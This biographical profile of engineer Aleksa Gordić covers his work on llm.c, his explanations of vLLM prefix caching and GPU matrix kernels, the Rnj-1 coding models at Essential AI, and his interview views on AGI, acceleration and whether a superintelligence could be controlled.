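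## What has he done since, and what does he say about advanced AI?

Alongside his companies, Gordić took up the low-level engineering that makes large language models faster to train and run. He worked on Andrej Karpathy's llm.c project, published two long technical articles in 2025, and became a tech lead at Essential AI, Ashish Vaswani's lab. In June 2026 a journalist reported that Nvidia had hired Vaswani and others from the lab, but did not say whether Gordić was among them.

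### Training a model in plain C

Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, started llm.c in 2024. It trains LLMs in C and CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, without PyTorch or a similar toolkit.

Training a model requires calculating how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. Most people use PyTorch because it does this calculus automatically. In C, the programmer has to write it out. For example, a layer might multiply its input *X* by a table of parameters *W* to get *Y* = *XW*. Once the program has calculated *G*, which records how the error changes with each number in *Y*, it needs *X*ᵀ*G* to work out how to adjust *W*, and *GW*ᵀ to pass back to the previous layer, where ᵀ means swapping a table's rows and columns. The programmer has to do this for every kind of layer, arrange the memory by hand, and spread the work over thousands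 of small processors on the chip. The advantage is that one person can read the whole program and see what the hardware is doing.

Gordić had the right background for this, having learned C on microcontrollers and written C++ at Microsoft. On his GitHub profile, gordicaleksa, he calls himself "one of 3 main devs" on the project but does not say which parts he wrote. He also lists work on airoboros, a program that generates examples for teaching models to follow instructions.

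### The vLLM and GPU articles

When Gordić worked at DeepMind, Google's internal tools hid much of how a large model runs across many chips. His article *Inside vLLM* explains this for vLLM, open-source software that runs a trained model for many users at once. He recommends first splitting each layer across the chips in one machine, because they exchange data faster than chips in different machines. He based the article on the code as of 9 August 2025. The vLLM project republished it on its own site, so its developers presumably thought it was sound.

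One technique he explains is prefix caching, which saves a model from processing the same opening text twice. As a model reads a prompt, it produces intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, which it needs again for later tokens. vLLM stores them in blocks of 16 tokens. Suppose a bank's assistant starts every conversation with the same 800 tokens of instructions, followed by a customer's 30-token question:

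1. vLLM cuts the prompt into blocks. The instructions fill the first 50 exactly.
2. For each full block, it calculates a hash, a short code based on the block's tokens and the hash of the block before.
3. It checks whether it has already stored results under those hashes. For the first customer it finds none, so the model processes all 830 tokens.
4. When a second customer asks something else, the first 50 hashes match. vLLM reuses those results, and the model processes only the 30 new tokens.

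Each hash has to include the previous one because a token's results depend on everything before it, so the same 16 tokens would need different results after a different opening. If the instructions were 810 tokens long, the last ten would not fill a block, and the model would have to process them again every time. Prefix caching shortens only the wait for the first word of the answer, since the model still has to generate the rest one token at a time.

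Gordić also criticized parts of vLLM. The software can speed up generation by finding an earlier place where the latest tokens occurred and copying what came next as a guess at the next few tokens. It used the first match, and he suggested that the most recent one would be more natural. He also tried a faster add-on for moving stored results between chips, but ran into bugs and used a simpler one in his examples.

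Gordić's *Inside NVIDIA GPUs*, dated 29 September 2025, is about the GPU programs, called kernels, that multiply matrices (tables of numbers). Transformers do most of their arithmetic this way, both in training and in use. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion additions and multiplications on only 34 million numbers, so each number is used 4,096 times. Fetching a number from main memory every time would be very slow, so fast kernels copy small tiles of each matrix into memory next to the arithmetic units and reuse them there.

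These articles are better evidence of his ability than his job titles, because other engineers can check them against the code and the hardware.

### Essential AI and Rnj-1

In his profile as of 27 June 2026, Gordić describes himself as a tech lead for two models, Rnj-1 and Rnj-1.5, at Vaswani's lab, Essential AI. A tech lead directs a team's technical work, often without managing the people. The lab's documentation for the first model, *Rnj-1*, names no individuals, so the only evidence for his title is his own statement.

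He gives no starting date either. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, dates Rnj-1's release to 7 December 2025 (*Rnj 1 Instruct*, 2025). If Gordić worked on Rnj-1 before it came out, he had probably left P-1 AI by that date, just over seven months after the company announced its funding.

Rnj-1, pronounced "range-one", has 8.3 billion parameters and open weights, and its licence allows commercial use. It is only slightly larger than YugoGPT but took far more training, because Essential AI trained it from scratch and used 8.4 trillion tokens instead of tens of billions. This took about 4 × 10²³ operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. The lab then used another 380 billion tokens to extend the text the model could handle at once from 8,000 tokens to 32,000, and 150 billion more to teach it to follow instructions.

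According to The Decoder's *Transformer co-creator Vaswani unveils high-performance Rnj-1 coding model*, Essential AI concentrated on the first and largest stage of training. It deliberately kept later stages, such as reinforcement learning, short so that others could adapt the model to their own needs.

Rnj-1's best-known result is 20.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model has to change a project's code so that the tests pass, and in this version it can use only a command line. Qwen 3 8B, a Chinese model of about the same size, scored 4.5% when Essential AI tested it with step-by-step reasoning switched off, which probably widened the gap. The lab called Rnj-1 "an order of magnitude stronger" than comparable models on this test, but its score was less than five times Qwen's. In December 2025, 20.8% was a good score for a model small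 enough to run on a laptop, though the leading commercial models were already solving most of the set.

The model tends to write code even when nobody has asked for any, and it sometimes identifies itself as another company's model. Essential AI thinks the second problem may come from training data that includes text about or by other models.

Gordić calls the two models the "strongest 8B USA LLM for code/STEM". The SWE-bench score gives the claim some support, but the claim is narrow, and much of the evidence comes from tests that his employer ran. Essential AI reported that on a test of six programming languages, Rnj-1 came close to the strongest model in its comparison but did not match it.

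Rnj-1.5 is on Essential AI's own Hugging Face account, which confirms that the lab released it. The Rundown AI's *Rnj-1 at a glance* describes it as another 8-billion-parameter model that is better at coding and can take in 160,000 tokens at once.

Text of that length takes a lot of memory because of the keys and values that vLLM stores in blocks. Rnj-1 produces about 131 kilobytes of them per token, so 160,000 tokens would take up 21 gigabytes, more than the model's own parameters at two bytes each. Rnj-1.5 needs less memory because it has block-local attention, in which some layers use only the current stretch of text instead of everything before it. The layout appears in *rnj 1.5 instruct*, a version that the Hugging Face user pszemraj repackaged to work with standard software. It has 21 local layers out of 32, apparently with stretches of 8,192 tokens. If the model's other dimensions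 are the same as Rnj-1's, this would reduce the 21 gigabytes to about 8. The Rundown AI notes that the model is meant for reading long texts and sometimes produces junk when it writes very long ones.

### Did he go to Nvidia?

The journalist Sharon Goldman reported around 20 June 2026 that Vaswani and other members of Essential AI had joined Nvidia's Nemotron team, which develops the chipmaker's language models. Goldman (2026) cited unnamed sources and called the move an "acquihire", a deal in which a company takes on another's staff mainly for their skills. She suggested that Essential AI may have had trouble raising money and that Nvidia may have wanted to take the lab away from AMD, a rival chipmaker.

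Her post does not name Gordić. A week later, his profile still mentioned Vaswani's lab and not Nvidia, but he doesn't always update it, as the status line left over from P-1 AI shows. He could have moved with Vaswani, stayed at Essential AI or gone somewhere else. His latest confirmed job is therefore the one at Essential AI, and it is confirmed only up to some point in the first half of 2026.

### His views on advanced AI

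In April 2024, while he was running Runa AI, Gordić told the SuperDataScience podcast that scaling up existing methods with more data and computing power would get AI "very, very, very far". He didn't know whether it would be enough to reach artificial general intelligence, but said "it feels like it can", and gave no date for when that might happen.

In December 2020, Gordić suggested to Analytics India Magazine that progress might come from combining machine learning on graphs, reinforcement learning and Bayesian methods, which express what a model knows as probabilities. By 2024 he had changed his mind. When the interviewer reminded him of the suggestion that year, he said it had been a guess with "no deeper insight", from before LLMs took over the field.

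A story from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, persuaded him about LLMs. In the story, a crime novel ends with the detective saying "the killer is" and a name. A model that predicts the next word has to supply the name, and the easiest way to get it right is to understand the plot. The way training penalizes errors supports this up to a point. The penalty for each word is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right one. If it treats five suspects as equally likely, *p* is 0.2 and the penalty is 1.61. If it uses the clues to give the killer a probability of 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.11.

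But that is one word in a novel, and a model could do fairly well by always picking the least likely character. The story shows why training to predict text can reward understanding, but not how much a particular model understands.

The interviewer also raised an argument by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times more data than the largest LLM, mostly through the eyes. Gordić largely agreed, but pointed out that the labs were already training on images and sound. He added that a baby does not start from zero, because evolution has done the equivalent of pre-training. He admitted that people always compare the mind to the latest machine. The comparison is also loose because the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, far too little to record a brain's connections the way a parameter file records a model's.

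He expected gains from letting LLMs reason before answering, or generate several answers and choose the best, perhaps using the kind of search in DeepMind's game-playing programs. This was a good guess, though others had made it by then. That September, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length.

He concluded from all this that "we need to accelerate". He was not very worried about the energy LLMs consume, because he expected some of the huge models of 2024 to run on very small devices within five years. He did not consider that people might use cheaper models so much more that total consumption rises. He also thought only better technology, such as fusion power, would solve environmental problems, and he hoped for progress against cancer. He distanced himself from what he called a "dogma", apparently effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance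 as fast as possible.

He was hopeful about work in the near future. He said people once had to memorise every transaction or do calculations by hand, and machines had gradually freed them for more creative work. He was already using ChatGPT and a coding assistant every day. He called AI tutors the only way to give every pupil personal attention, since one teacher can't adapt to 30 children at once.

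He was much less sure about what would happen after superintelligence, when people might struggle to find purpose. He took some comfort from chess, because people still play it and have learned new moves from programs that beat them. But he noted that a chess program can do only one thing, so the example may not carry over to AGI.

He was also unsure whether people could control such a system. "We don't know what happens," he said. LeCun had argued that less intelligent people often control more intelligent ones, as when a chief executive manages brilliant employees. Gordić thought LeCun was overlooking the size of the gap. An AI that could improve itself might be ahead of us by far more than "tens of IQ points", and he compared the difference to that between a cat and a human.

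This is hard to reconcile with his call to accelerate, because if nobody knows whether people could control a superintelligence, building one sooner leaves less time to find out. Someone could hold both views if they believed, for example, that the benefits outweigh the danger or that safety research will keep up, but Gordić made neither argument. He said almost nothing in the interview about alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and he did not discuss regulation.
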